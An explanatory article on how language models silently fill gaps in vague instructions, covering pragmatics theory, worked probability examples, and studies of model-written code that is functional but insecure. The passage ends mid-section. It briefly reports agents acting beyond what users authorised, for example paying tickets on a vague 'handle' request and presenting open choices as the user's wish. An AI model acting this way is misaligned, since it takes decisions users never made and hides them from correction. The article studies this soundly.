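# How language models fill gaps when turning vague instructions into precise objectives

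## What a vague instruction leaves undecided

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now do much of the work of turning a one- or two-line request into a program, a database query or a scoring formula. A request can make sense in English and still leave questions open, but a program has to do something definite with every input it receives. The model therefore fills in whatever the person left out, often without mentioning it.

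A stock exercise from programming interviews shows how much that can amount to. The user has a list of whole numbers and a target value, and asks a model to "find two numbers that add up to the target". Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, examined the seven-line solution that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote. Code with the properties Wu describes looks like this:

```python
def find_pair(nums, target):
    seen = {}
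    for i, x in enumerate(nums):
        if target - x in seen:
            return [seen[target - x], i]
        seen[x] = i
    return []
```

Given the list 1, 2, 4, 5 and the target 6, this function returns [1, 2], the positions of the numbers 2 and 4, counted from zero. A user who expected the numbers themselves would read the output as 1 and 2, which add up to 3. The function never reaches the other valid pair, 1 and 5, because it stops at the first match. When no pair exists, it returns an empty list, where another programmer might have raised an error.

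Wu also counts the algorithm as a choice. The code stores the numbers it has already checked, which is faster than comparing every pair but uses more memory. The choice of algorithm can also change the result, since a program that compares every pair in order would find 1 and 5 first and return [0, 3].

### Underspecification, ambiguity and vagueness

The two-numbers request is underspecified, which means that even in context it fits several results that differ in important ways. Its words are all clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) illustrates underspecification with a speaker who has sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto and announces a visit to "one of my sisters". Listeners understand the sentence but can't tell which city the speaker is going to.

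Vagueness differs from ambiguity. An ambiguous word, such as "bat", has two or more separate meanings, and the listener has to pick one. A vague word has a single meaning without a sharp boundary. "Tall" is the usual example. There is no fact of the matter about whether a man of 1.8 metres is tall, according to the definition of vagueness that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Somebody therefore has to choose the cut-off for a program that selects tall men, because no amount of research could discover it.

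Some words are both ambiguous and vague. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, give the example of "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Even when a reader takes it to mean emotional harm, borderline cases remain.

Ambiguity and vagueness are properties of language, but underspecification also depends on context. A diner who orders filet mignon without mentioning cooking still expects it cooked, while the same words at a butcher's counter are a request for raw meat. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) defines a request as underspecified when the request and the available context together fail to determine the intended actions. An ambiguous word therefore causes no problem if the context makes clear which sense is meant.

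There is some evidence that models process ambiguous and general words differently. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, trained small models from scratch on recipes and children's stories in which they had merged pairs of words. "Marmelade" and "structure" became the ambiguous "structalade", while "mango" and "papaya" became a general term, "papango". The models' internal activity separated the senses of the ambiguous words according to context, but the general terms stayed general. These were tiny models, so the result may not carry over to large ones. It is consistent with how general words are used in text, since a story can mention fruit throughout without naming the kind, although a program that looks up the fruit's price needs the kind to be specified.

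### The formal picture

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, write *d* for a task description, *I(d)* for the set of programs that are feasible interpretations of it, and *P\** for the program the user intended:

*I(d)* = {*P*₁, *P*₂, …}, with *P\** ∈ *I(d)*

Two programs count as the same interpretation of a description if they give the same output on every test input. A description is underspecified when it has more than one interpretation. The model returns a single program, which doesn't show how many interpretations the description allowed.

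Their example is a function that returns the maximum of a list mixing whole numbers, decimals and text. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number of either kind, in trial after trial, while the tests that came with the task required the largest whole number. For a list containing 3, 7.5 and the letter "a", the two readings give 7.5 and 3. (That the model kept giving the same answer also means that repeated sampling may not reveal the open choice.)

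Assuming a single intended program is a simplification, since a user may be happy with several. *Position* (Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend, 2026) describes a task by its explicit constraints, which the user states, and its implicit constraints, which the user expects the result to meet without stating them. Each constraint is a yes-or-no test on a possible output, and the acceptable outputs are those that pass every test. An output that meets every explicit constraint can still fail an implicit one. The model can infer some of the implicit constraints from context but has to guess the rest.

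The same picture covers the other kinds of exact result that people now ask models to write:

- Code has to return something, or fail in some particular way, on every input.
- A query asks a database for a figure or a set of records, and has to name the exact tables, rows and dates behind it.
- A constraint is a condition that every acceptable solution or action must meet, such as a ceiling on cost.
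- A reward function is a formula that scores behaviour, and a learning system adjusts itself to raise the score.
- A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, by which a judge scores an answer.

### Recognising an implicit assumption

Wu calls a proposition an implicit assumption if the prompt does not state it, the code behaves as though it were true, and some alternative would also satisfy the prompt but produce meaningfully different code. Two versions of the code are meaningfully different if they behave observably differently on at least one input that the prompt does not exclude.

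The two-numbers function meets every criterion above, including the one about the algorithm, because the list 1, 2, 4, 5 exposes the difference. The consequences are more serious in Wu's other example, a request for a login system that "checks credentials and returns a session token". The generated code could pass every functional test and still be unfit to deploy, because in fewer than a dozen lines it stored passwords with MD5, a weak scrambling method, and kept the record of who was logged in only in working memory, where a restart would erase it.

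The third condition requires most of the judgement, because someone has to decide which alternatives are realistic. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, faced this problem when collecting programming tasks with two defensible readings. A model drafted the candidates, and the review rejected ten of them as contrived. In one, joining the contents of an empty collection might return the number 1, a convention without any basis.

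Wu's test is also based only on the prompt. Suppose a company's style guide requires functions to raise an error on failure, and the model writes one that does. The choice meets all three conditions, but it is a settled choice because the context already determined it. An open choice is one that neither the wording nor the context determines, and it becomes a silent choice when the model makes it without telling the user.

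### Why nobody specifies everything

Writing better instructions helps, but only up to a point. Mitsui notes that a request for a function that computes the volume of a sphere from its radius leaves open what a negative radius means. For a radius of −2, one reasonable program reports an error and another returns −33.51. One more sentence in the request would settle this, but each further gap would need another. Mitsui writes that "a requirement that settled every such question would be the program".

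In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez describes a specification that was already close to code. OpenAI had published it for Symphony, a tool that coordinates coding agents, and invited people to have an agent build the tool from it. The specification was about a sixth as long as the accompanying program and contained database layouts, a formula for retry delays and passages of pseudocode. Gonzalez asked Anthropic's Claude Code to build a Haskell version from it. The result had several bugs, and after repairs it still hung on a request to create an empty repository. This was one attempt with an agent of early 2026, so it is weak evidence of what agents can build today, but the specification's resemblance to code does not depend on the agent.

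Wagner and colleagues turn the point into a calculation about length. Let *H(Y)* be the average number of bits it takes to single out the output a user has in mind. Let σ be the number of those bits that must reach the result for it to be acceptable: close to zero for "generate a poem", and equal to *H(Y)* for an exact copy of a particular image. An English description costs at least σ + Δ, where Δ is the overhead of using a language built for every subject. A formal description costs *H(Y)* + *R* however fussy the task is, where *R* is the formal language's own redundancy. English is therefore certain to be the longer route once

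σ > *H(Y)* + *R* − Δ.

Since σ cannot exceed *H(Y)*, this can happen only when *R* is smaller than Δ, that is, when the formal language is not too wordy. The result is only about length, so a long English description may still take less effort for someone who cannot program.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models inferred 41.1% of unspecified requirements by default. It also found that writing all the requirements into the prompt did not consistently help. Models have a limited ability to follow many instructions at once, and requirements can conflict.

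Most users wouldn't want a complete specification. Even a program specifies only what matters to its author. For example, the command x = 1 + 2 sets the value of x but leaves its location in memory to the machine. People also leave details out of instructions because those details don't matter to them.

### Three kinds of missing detail

What a model should do about a gap depends on why the gap is there.

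Sometimes the context settles the choice. A user who asks for a fix to a Python file wants the fix in Python. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, treats this as a background standard that users might not mention even if asked about their goals. The model should default to the answer the context gives, and it errs if it misses that answer or reads in more than is there. Anthropic says a model should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who wants an essay to flow better, for example, is probably not asking for new content.

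In other cases **the user has a preference but did not state it**. She and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent, a model that can act through software tools, to "handle" a request. The agent automatically pays overdue tickets, but the user might have wanted it to reject the request or just report it. The right response depends on what the user wanted, so a wrong guess is a failure. A good default is to do what most people in that position would want, provided a mistake is easy to undo. When it isn't, as with a payment, the sensible default is to hold off and show the user what is pending.

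The hardest gaps to fill are those where the user has no preference until shown the options. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and answer ten questions about features such as neckline and material. None could answer all ten directly. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking to see examples, and 75% of the time after asking for a technical explanation. The study is small, and it counted any written answer as a preference, however weakly held. Still, it is evidence against the idea that users have a full specification in mind and just don't type it.

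When a user hasn't yet formed a preference, a model's default cannot be accurate, but it can be easy to change and shown alongside the alternatives. Saracay and colleagues also measured what happens without that help, using simulated shoppers whose preferences formed only as an agent showed or explained things. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the full preferences at the start, while the shopper and model together reached 27.6% after five turns of conversation.

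Wagner and colleagues add two other kinds of gap. One is delegation, as when a manager tells an engineer to "handle the deployment." The manager has no view on the details but would reject some outcomes, so a good default is what a competent engineer would do. The other is true indifference, where any choice will do. A single request can mix several kinds of gap, or change kind midway. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark with simulated users, includes preferences that emerge only during the conversation, and these were among the hardest for every model tested.

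*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models systematically fail to distinguish cases where a user's stated preferences determine an action from cases where they do not. A model that cannot tell the difference will treat an open choice as though the user had already made it. An agent built on such a model may do something the user never authorised and present it as the user's wish.

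When people disagree about what a word means, a model's interpretation of it affects more than the user who gave the instruction. In 2023 an Iowa school district, under a law against library books depicting "sex acts", had ChatGPT screen its catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a model that settles the meaning of such a term takes over a decision that people would otherwise debate and have to justify. Letting the model settle it would not be a good default even if the model guessed what one administrator had in mind.

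### Where defaults come from

The most natural explanation for many defaults is their frequency in the training data. In the best-known version of the two-numbers exercise, on the practice site LeetCode, the required output is the numbers' positions, and every input has exactly one solution. GPT-4o's answer included both features, though the prompt contained neither. This is consistent with the frequency explanation but doesn't prove it. Relying on frequency carries a risk, according to Regneri and colleagues, because a fair model has to handle rare readings as well as frequent ones when a word leaves gender or nationality open.

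Developers then reshape these habits through further training, including training on people's judgements of which answers are better. Some of this training deliberately aims at published defaults, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defines as the assistant's "best guess" when neither the user nor the developer has specified a preference. OpenAI concedes that training can also teach behaviour that contradicts its published defaults, so they are a guide to what a model will do, but only testing can confirm it.

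Other defaults come from the product. A company that builds on a model can change a default for everyone who uses its product by writing a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages. In programming, project files can settle questions that the prompt leaves open, for example through a style guide or a choice of framework. The model fills any remaining gaps, and a different model may fill them differently. Yang and colleagues found that underspecified prompts were twice as likely to get worse after a change of model or prompt, sometimes with a loss of more than 20% in accuracy.

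## Inferring what the speaker meant

When an instruction leaves something out, a model can use the speaker's choice of words as evidence of what they meant, rather than always relying on habit, since people tend to leave out what they expect the listener to work out. Pragmatics, a field within linguistics and philosophy, studies how listeners infer what is left unsaid.

### Cooperation and implicature

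The philosopher Paul Grice argued in "Logic and Conversation" (1975) that listeners can infer so much because conversation is usually cooperative. Each party expects the other to say what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Grice called this the cooperative principle and spelled it out in maxims of four kinds:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
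- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or have no evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying. The listener infers it by assuming that the speaker is being cooperative. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, someone asks "Could you close the door?" and the listener closes it, although the sentence is literally a question about ability. The encyclopedia also gives Grice's example of a driver who is low on gas and hears that there is a station around the corner. The driver infers that the station is open, because the remark would be irrelevant if it were shut.

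This reasoning fails when the speaker is not following the maxims. Lecture notes from the University of Washington list several ways speakers depart from them, from openly flouting a maxim to simply violating it. A user typing a prompt in a hurry may give too little information and mean nothing by the omission. A listener who takes the omission as deliberate will infer something the user didn't intend.

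Speakers can also take an implicature back, which linguists call cancellation. "Some athletes smoke" suggests that not all of them do, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "Some athletes smoke; indeed, all do" is not a contradiction. Cancellation gives a rough way to separate the literal meaning of an instruction from what a listener adds. "Sort the scores" may suggest lowest first, but "sort the scores, highest first" is consistent, while "sort the scores in ascending order, highest first" is not. The test is only rough because none of the usual marks of an implicature is fail-safe (Allott 2018, *Conversational implicature*).

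### Preferred readings and common ground

Grice showed how a listener could derive an implicature in principle. The linguist Stephen Levinson, in *Presumptive Meanings* (2000), developed a theory of preferred interpretations, which listeners adopt unless something in the context blocks them. The theory has three heuristics. The Q-heuristic is that what the speaker could easily have said but didn't is probably not the case, so "some" suggests "not all". The I-heuristic is that plain wording describes the ordinary case, and the M-heuristic is that unusual wording signals an unusual one. For example, "sort the list" calls for the usual kind of sorting, while "get the list into some sort of order" leaves a listener unsure whether the usual kind would do.

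Linguists disagree about how many such principles there are. Allott counts two in one rival theory and a single principle of relevance in another. *A critique of Levinson's view of Q- and M-inferences in historical pragmatics* (2004) argues that Q and M cannot be distinguished consistently. For judging a model's defaults, it is more useful to separate inferences that compare the speaker's words with others the speaker might have used (Q and M) from inferences based on what is typical (I).

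Both need shared background knowledge. The psychologist Herbert Clark studied this as common ground, which is what both parties know and know that they share. For example, a model may have read in an old project file that the user's office starts its week on Sunday, but the user can't rely on that without knowing that the model has read the file.

People also have to work to build common ground. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) calls the ways they do this "grounding acts": asking what the other person meant, asking a follow-up question, or signalling understanding.

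Responding without checking the speaker's assumptions can hide a mismatch in beliefs. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example of Peter, who thinks France has a king and asks Mary how old the king is. If Mary replies "65", Peter keeps his false belief and now has reason to think Mary shares it. Users make similar assumptions when they give instructions. A user who says "Delete the old backup" assumes there is exactly one. If there are two and an agent deletes the older, the user still believes there was only one.

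### The rational speech acts model

In 2012, the cognitive scientists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned Grice's reasoning into a calculation called the rational speech acts model. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) sets out the model's three steps as follows, where *u* is an utterance and *w* is a possible meaning.

1. A literal listener, *L*₀, knows only what words mean. ℒ(*u*, *w*) is 1 if *u* is true of *w* and 0 otherwise:
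 *L*₀(*w* | *u*) ∝ ℒ(*u*, *w*)
2. A speaker, *S*₁, picks an utterance that would lead the literal listener to the right meaning. The rationality parameter β controls how reliably the speaker picks the best one:
 *S*₁(*u* | *w*) ∝ exp(β · ln *L*₀(*w* | *u*))
3. A pragmatic listener, *L*₁, works backwards from the utterance to the meaning that would best explain it, taking into account the prior probability *P*(*w*) of each meaning:
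 *L*₁(*w* | *u*) ∝ *S*₁(*u* | *w*) · *P*(*w*)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so at each step we divide by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. When β is 1, the speaker formula simplifies to *S*₁(*u* | *w*) ∝ *L*₀(*w* | *u*).

Suppose a user wants a list in either ascending or descending order, and can say either "sort" or "sort descending". The two orders are equally likely beforehand, extra words carry no penalty, and β is 1. "Sort" is true of both orders, so the literal listener gives each a probability of 1/2. "Sort descending" is true only of descending order.

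A speaker who wants ascending order has only one usable utterance, "sort", and says it with probability 1. For a speaker who wants descending order, "sort" scores 1/2 and "sort descending" scores 1. Dividing each score by their total, 3/2, gives a probability of 1/3 for "sort" and 2/3 for "sort descending".

When the pragmatic listener hears "sort", ascending order gets a weight of 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 and descending order gets 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, so ascending has a probability of 3/4. Neither the word nor the prior favours ascending order, so this default comes entirely from the listener's reasoning that someone who wanted descending order would probably have said so.

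If speakers can also say "sort ascending", one who wants ascending order has a more precise option too, and says plain "sort" with probability 1/3, just like one who wants descending order. A listener who hears "sort" therefore again assigns probability 1/2 to each order.

Priors can also undo the default. If the list is a leaderboard and the listener expects descending order three times out of four, the original pair of utterances gives ascending a weight of 1 × 1/4 and descending an equal weight of 1/3 × 3/4, so the probability of ascending falls from 3/4 to 1/2. With all three utterances available, "sort" carries no information about the order, so the probability of descending stays at its prior of 3/4.

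Raising the rationality parameter β to 2 in the original example makes the speaker more careful, and the probability of ascending rises to 5/6. A listener infers more from an omission when they think the speaker chose the words carefully.

A default of this kind is therefore only as good as the listener's priors and the alternatives the listener considers. Researchers have usually written the alternatives by hand. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, had language models generate them instead, and found that the models reliably proposed alternatives suited to the calculation. The models did less well at judging the alternatives on formal or theoretical measures. A language model's ability to list things a speaker might have said therefore doesn't show that it can tell which of them this particular speaker had in mind.

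### Inferring goals from instructions

To follow an instruction, a listener often needs to know what the speaker is trying to achieve. *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (Fried, Andreas and Klein, 2017) tests programs that follow directions through a virtual building. One direction was to walk along the blue carpet "and you pass two objects". A conventional program went too far, stopping at a spot that also fitted the words. The pragmatic version stopped earlier, because a speaker who wanted the longer route would have found it easier to say "go to the sofa". This kind of reasoning improved accuracy by up to 10% in most of the settings tested.

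Sumers and colleagues tested when pragmatic reasoning helps and when it hurts. People acted as guides for tourists picking mushrooms, whose value depended on their colour and texture. A guide could give an instruction, such as "take the spotted green mushroom", or a description, such as "spotted is worth +1". Some tourists would visit only the patch in front of the guide, while others would go on alone to one or three more. Guides preferred to give instructions to tourists visiting a single patch and descriptions to the rest.

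The researchers then gave the 2,772 utterances from 99 guides to simulated listeners. The literal listener followed an instruction if it could and picked at random if the named mushroom was missing. The pragmatic listener inferred which feature values would have led the guide to say what they said, and used those values in every patch. It also inferred how many stops the guide was planning for. Across all the patches a tourist might meet, the literal listener's picks were worth 0.79 on average and the pragmatic listener's 0.94.

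All of the gain came from instructions. Reading them pragmatically added 0.42 on average, because the listener treated an order to take one mushroom as information about the others. On descriptions, the pragmatic listener lost 0.07. The model predicted that guides would exaggerate if that led to better picks, calling a feature worth +2 when it was worth +1, so its listener allowed for exaggeration in the stated values. But the guides had almost always told the truth. Though small, the loss shows that a listener with the wrong idea of how people speak can do worse than one who takes them at their word.

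A person's actions also give evidence about their goal. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that watches what a person does as well as reading what they say. In one example, a person puts three plates on a table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" The request contains no number, but the plates suggest that the person wants three of each.

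The method is called inverse planning because it runs a planner backwards. For each possible goal *g*, the assistant computes a joint plan π that the person might have in mind for the two of them. It then asks how well that plan would explain each action *a* and each utterance *u* in the situation *s* where it occurred. Leaving out terms that are the same for every goal,

*P*(*g*, π | actions, words) ∝ *P*(*g*, π) × ∏ₜ *P*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, π) × *P*(*u*ₜ | *s*ₜ, π).

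A language model supplies part of the last factor by estimating how likely someone is to express a given command in those words. The assistant then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that are still plausible. If a person asks it to unlock "the red door" and there are two, it can choose the one that leads to both likely targets.

The assistant does not count its own actions as evidence. If it did, it might take its own inactivity as a sign that the person needed no help. A chatbot or coding agent could make a similar mistake by treating its own guess from earlier in the conversation as evidence of what the user wanted.

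On 30 puzzles involving keys, doors and gems, the assistant gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74. It gave 0.55 when it used only words and 0.31 when it used only actions. When it chose how to help, 97% of the options it chose were right, compared with 58% to 65% for programs that took the instruction literally. The human raters scored 83%. OpenAI's GPT-4V did worst at 39%, though it is an old model now and the puzzles needed a lot of spatial reasoning. The advantage over literal reading is convincing for this setting, but there were four possible goals, the assistant knew them all, and the method as tested has to check every goal in turn.

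### How well language models do it

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make such inferences unprompted, and whether they stop when the inferences turn out to be wrong. Two speakers gave instructions for building with coloured blocks, and some of the instructions left out a colour or a number. If someone asks for three blue blocks and then "two blocks" beside them, the natural reading is that the two are also blue. The natural reading was always right for one speaker, Pragmatic Pia, but wrong for eight of the twelve incomplete instructions from the other, Literal Lisa. After each attempt, the model saw the structure the speaker had wanted.

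In a second version, the model could ask one question per instruction. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question deducted 5. A builder who always went with the natural reading would earn 120 points on Pia's twelve incomplete instructions and lose 40 on Lisa's. One who asked about every gap would earn 60 with either speaker, so the best policy is to use the natural reading for Pia and ask questions when Lisa leaves a gap.

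| Model | Natural reading with Pia | Natural reading with Lisa | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 70% | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |

(The first two columns come from the version without questions. The questions are averages for a set of 20 instructions, and the last column covers both speakers.)

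None of the models found the best policy. GPT-5.1 adapted most to Lisa when it had to rate its confidence, lowering its ratings by 0.6 points on a four-point scale, but it never asked her a question. Gemini and Claude often asked questions, but almost regardless of who was speaking. In a comparable experiment, the people who asked questions did so in 27.5% of trials with Pia and 37.1% with Lisa, although nobody answered their questions.

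When asked to compare the speakers, the models also wrongly described Lisa as leaving out information more often. Both speakers left out the same amount, and the difference was that filling Lisa's gaps from context usually gave the wrong structure. The experiment tested models from 2025 on one narrow kind of inference, so newer models may adapt better. It does show that a model can be good at making an inference but bad at judging when to rely on it.

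Cancellation tests something similar within a single conversation. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) collects 271 short passages in which one remark implies something and a later remark weakens that implication. For example, Bo asks whether there is anything to help with, and Aya answers, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." This implies that Bo could buy them. Then Aya adds, "Though they must have gotten around to it by now."

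To count as correct, a model had to assign the implied statement a probability above 50% after the first remark and a lower probability after the second. On invented dialogues, people were correct on 90% of items and the best model, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning enabled, on 76%. On dialogues from real telephone conversations, people were correct on 72% and the same model on 40%.

GPT-5.4's judgment stayed the same 96% of the time when the second remark was irrelevant, but moved in the right direction only 32% of the time when the remark should have weakened or strengthened it. The 32% figure may exaggerate the problem because the researchers estimated this model's probabilities from ten sampled answers. Small changes would not show up, and if all ten answers were already "true", the estimate could not rise. The Qwen model's 40% is better evidence because the researchers read its probabilities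 directly.

They also checked what models would answer without seeing the remark. Two models still scored perfectly on the inference from "some" to "not all", even though they never saw the word "some". In terms of the rational speech acts model, a strong prior alone produced their answers. A user who sees only the right answer can't tell whether it came from the prior or from reasoning about what was said, but the difference matters when someone means something unusual.

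An earlier study by Shaikh and colleagues examined whether models use grounding acts, such as asking for clarification, to establish common ground. They took conversations from emotional support, language teaching and charity fundraising, stopped them before each turn by the helper, teacher or fundraiser, and had GPT-3.5 write that turn. The model's turns were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act. In emotional support, 3% of the human turns asked for clarification and none of the model's did.

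To find out where this came from, they trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages and tested it at ten points in each. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate good answers, which had no measurable effect on how well its grounding acts matched people's. In the second, preference optimization, it learned from pairs of answers to favour the better one, and the match got steadily worse. A likely reason is that 13.8% of the preferred answers in the training data contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones.

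Preference optimization mainly worsened the timing of the model's clarifying questions. The final model asked for clarification slightly more often than before, 0.9% of the time instead of 0.5%, but not where people did. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions had a similar result. Its follow-up questions rose from 11% of turns to 42%, well above the human 28%, with little improvement in timing. These are 2023 models, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. The finding about training is more lasting, because any method that rewards answers one at a time can teach a model to answer without asking first.

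### Is silent gap-filling safe?

There is a good case that a model skilled enough at implicature can fill gaps without saying so. If the user did convey something by implicature, they had already settled the choice, and the model has understood the request rather than guessed. Users rarely want to be told "I have assumed that you wanted the door closed." Asking has a downside too. In the block-building game, a builder who trusted Pia would have earned twice as much on the incomplete instructions as one who kept checking. People leave things out because they expect others to fill them in, and a listener who refuses to do so is uncooperative.

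Inference works as long as the model has the context that the user is relying on. The experiments in which it did well were set up to provide that context. Pia left out only what the previous instruction supplied, and the assistant with the keys and doors could see the whole map. Outside an experiment, the missing fact may be in an e-mail, a meeting or the user's head. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, imagines a head of state who tells an AI assistant to write to the defence ministry without specifying whether the letter should order an action or only prepare for one. The intended meaning is obvious to the head of state, but the assistant picks the more consequential reading, and nothing in the letter shows that it made a choice.

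The model may also be wrong about the user's alternatives. In the sorting example, the listener reached 3/4 for ascending order because a speaker who wanted descending order would probably have said so. That only follows if the speaker thought of saying it. Suppose there is a probability *q* that "sort descending" occurred to the user, and that otherwise the user just says "sort" whatever order they want. Someone who wants descending order then says "sort" with probability 1 − 2*q*/3, and the listener should give ascending order a probability of

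1 / (2 − 2*q*/3).

When *q* is 1, this is the original 3/4. When *q* is 1/2 it is 0.6, and when *q* is 0 it is 1/2, because the omission is no longer evidence of what the user meant. Doing the original calculation more skillfully doesn't help, because the mistake is in its inputs. The mistake is easy to make with people who are not programmers. A model may have a dozen options for sorting a list that have never occurred to the user, and the user didn't decide against them by not mentioning them. Some users, like the sweater shoppers in Saracay and colleagues' study, have no preference until they see the options, so there is no intended meaning to find.

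People cope with bad inferences in conversation partly by noticing and correcting them. According to research that Abbaschian cites, someone starts a correction about once every 1.4 minutes, but people are less likely to do so when they know they are talking to an artificial agent. Correction is even harder when a model chooses an interpretation silently, because users cannot correct an inference they don't know about.

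An unstated choice matters more when it doesn't show in the result. If a program lists applicants from lowest to highest score and the user wanted the reverse, the user can see the mistake in the first line of output, so not mentioning the choice does little harm. The handling of ties is harder to notice. Many sorting programs leave applicants with equal scores in the order they entered the list, which may be the order in which they applied. If two applicants are tied for the last available place, the one listed earlier gets it, and the user who typed "sort" may never learn that there was a choice.

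## Unstated requirements in software

Code makes silent choices easy to study, because anyone can run a program and see what it does in cases the request didn't cover. Wu examined 180 model-written programs, each from an ambiguous prompt, and recorded 676 implicit assumptions. Every program contained at least two. They fall into six categories:

| Category | Share of tasks | Example of an assumption |
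|---|---|---|
| Input validation | 86% | The list that the function receives is never empty |
| Error policy | 81% | A failed call should return False instead of raising an error |
| Performance | 76% | Speed is worth the extra memory |
| Data format | 75% | The user wants the positions of the numbers, not the numbers |
| Persistence | 4% | Saving should replace the old records instead of adding to them |
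| Security | 3% | MD5 is good enough for storing passwords |

Wu derived the categories by reading 30 samples, with GPT-4o suggesting labels. Two developers then independently sorted 111 assumptions and agreed on 88.3% of them. Input validation and error policy were the hardest categories to tell apart. Code that rejects an empty list counts as input validation if it enforces something the caller is supposed to guarantee, and as error policy if the choice left open is how to report the failure.

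Other programs depend on how a function reports failure. Suppose a function that saves a file returns False when the disk is full. A program that doesn't check the returned value will continue as if the file had been saved, whereas an error would have stopped it.

The shares depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Persistence and security are rare because few of the 180 tasks involve storing data or protecting anything, and 3% of 180 is only about five tasks. The figure measures how often security questions came up, not how often models answer them badly. A developer who builds websites would meet security questions far more often.

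### Code that works but isn't secure

Wu's login system shows why the rarest category can matter most. A login system usually stores a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the program hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. This works equally well with MD5 and with bcrypt, a hash designed for passwords, so a test that tries the right password and then a wrong one passes with either hash.

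The difference matters when someone steals the database, because MD5 is fast enough to let the thief try huge numbers of guesses, whereas bcrypt is deliberately slow. The session tokens in Wu's example also had no expiry date, so a stolen token would keep working until the server restarted. Functional tests check what happens when people use the program as intended, so they miss weaknesses that matter only when someone misuses it. A user who has never heard of password hashing won't ask for a secure method and can't tell whether the program uses one.

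MD5 is probably no longer typical. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) compared model-written code with human answers from the programming site Stack Overflow and found that they differed most on password hashing. The models used functions made for passwords and scored near the top, while the human answers scored at the bottom. One highly rated human answer used a fast, general-purpose hash because it was written when that was common practice.

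Other parts of a login system are still weak. In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave a similar request to five coding assistants, including ones running GPT-5.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The plain version asked for registration, login and dashboard pages and told the assistant to make the result "production-ready". The researchers then read the code and attacked the running websites.

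The assistants consistently left out important protections, especially limits on repeated password guesses and safe handling of sessions. Asking for a "secure" system wasn't enough. Including a summary of the US government's authentication guidelines helped a good deal, but protection became comprehensive only when the assistants also had to check their code against the guidelines and fill the gaps. Some of the guidelines are stricter than a small website needs, but a limit on password guesses is reasonable. *SecureForge* (2026) also found that frontier models told to write secure code still produced vulnerable code more than 13% of the time.

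de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, measured the problem across 32 models and 380,800 short programs. Each of the 119 tasks involved an operation with a security risk, but none of the prompts mentioned security. One test checked whether the program worked and another attacked it. If *F* is the share of programs that worked and *S* is the share that worked and also withstood the attack, then

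gap = *F* − *S*

is the share that worked but was insecure. Among the newest flagship models it ranged from 0.13 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, to 0.28 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February. The share in everyday code is probably lower, since the benchmark consists entirely of risky tasks.

Newer models wrote more secure code overall, but some left out protections that earlier versions had included. In one task, the earlier models wrote code that searched for the caller's text exactly as written. Code from the newest flagship models of Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the text as a regular expression, a notation for text patterns. This lets an attacker submit a pattern that takes an enormous amount of computing time to match. Both versions of the code do what the prompt asks, so a developer who checked only that the search worked would not notice the change.

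Some libraries prevent this kind of silent choice. When the task was to verify a signed token, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the Python ones. The insecure Go programs accepted any of a family of signing algorithms. Python's library won't read a token until the programmer names the algorithm, so the model had to choose explicitly, and its choice was almost always safe.

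Models also leave out protections that they can describe. In *When Talk Isn't Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models write a DNS resolver, a program that looks up the internet address behind a website's name. A resolver can guard against forged replies by sending the name in a random mix of capital and small letters and rejecting any reply that doesn't copy the mix.

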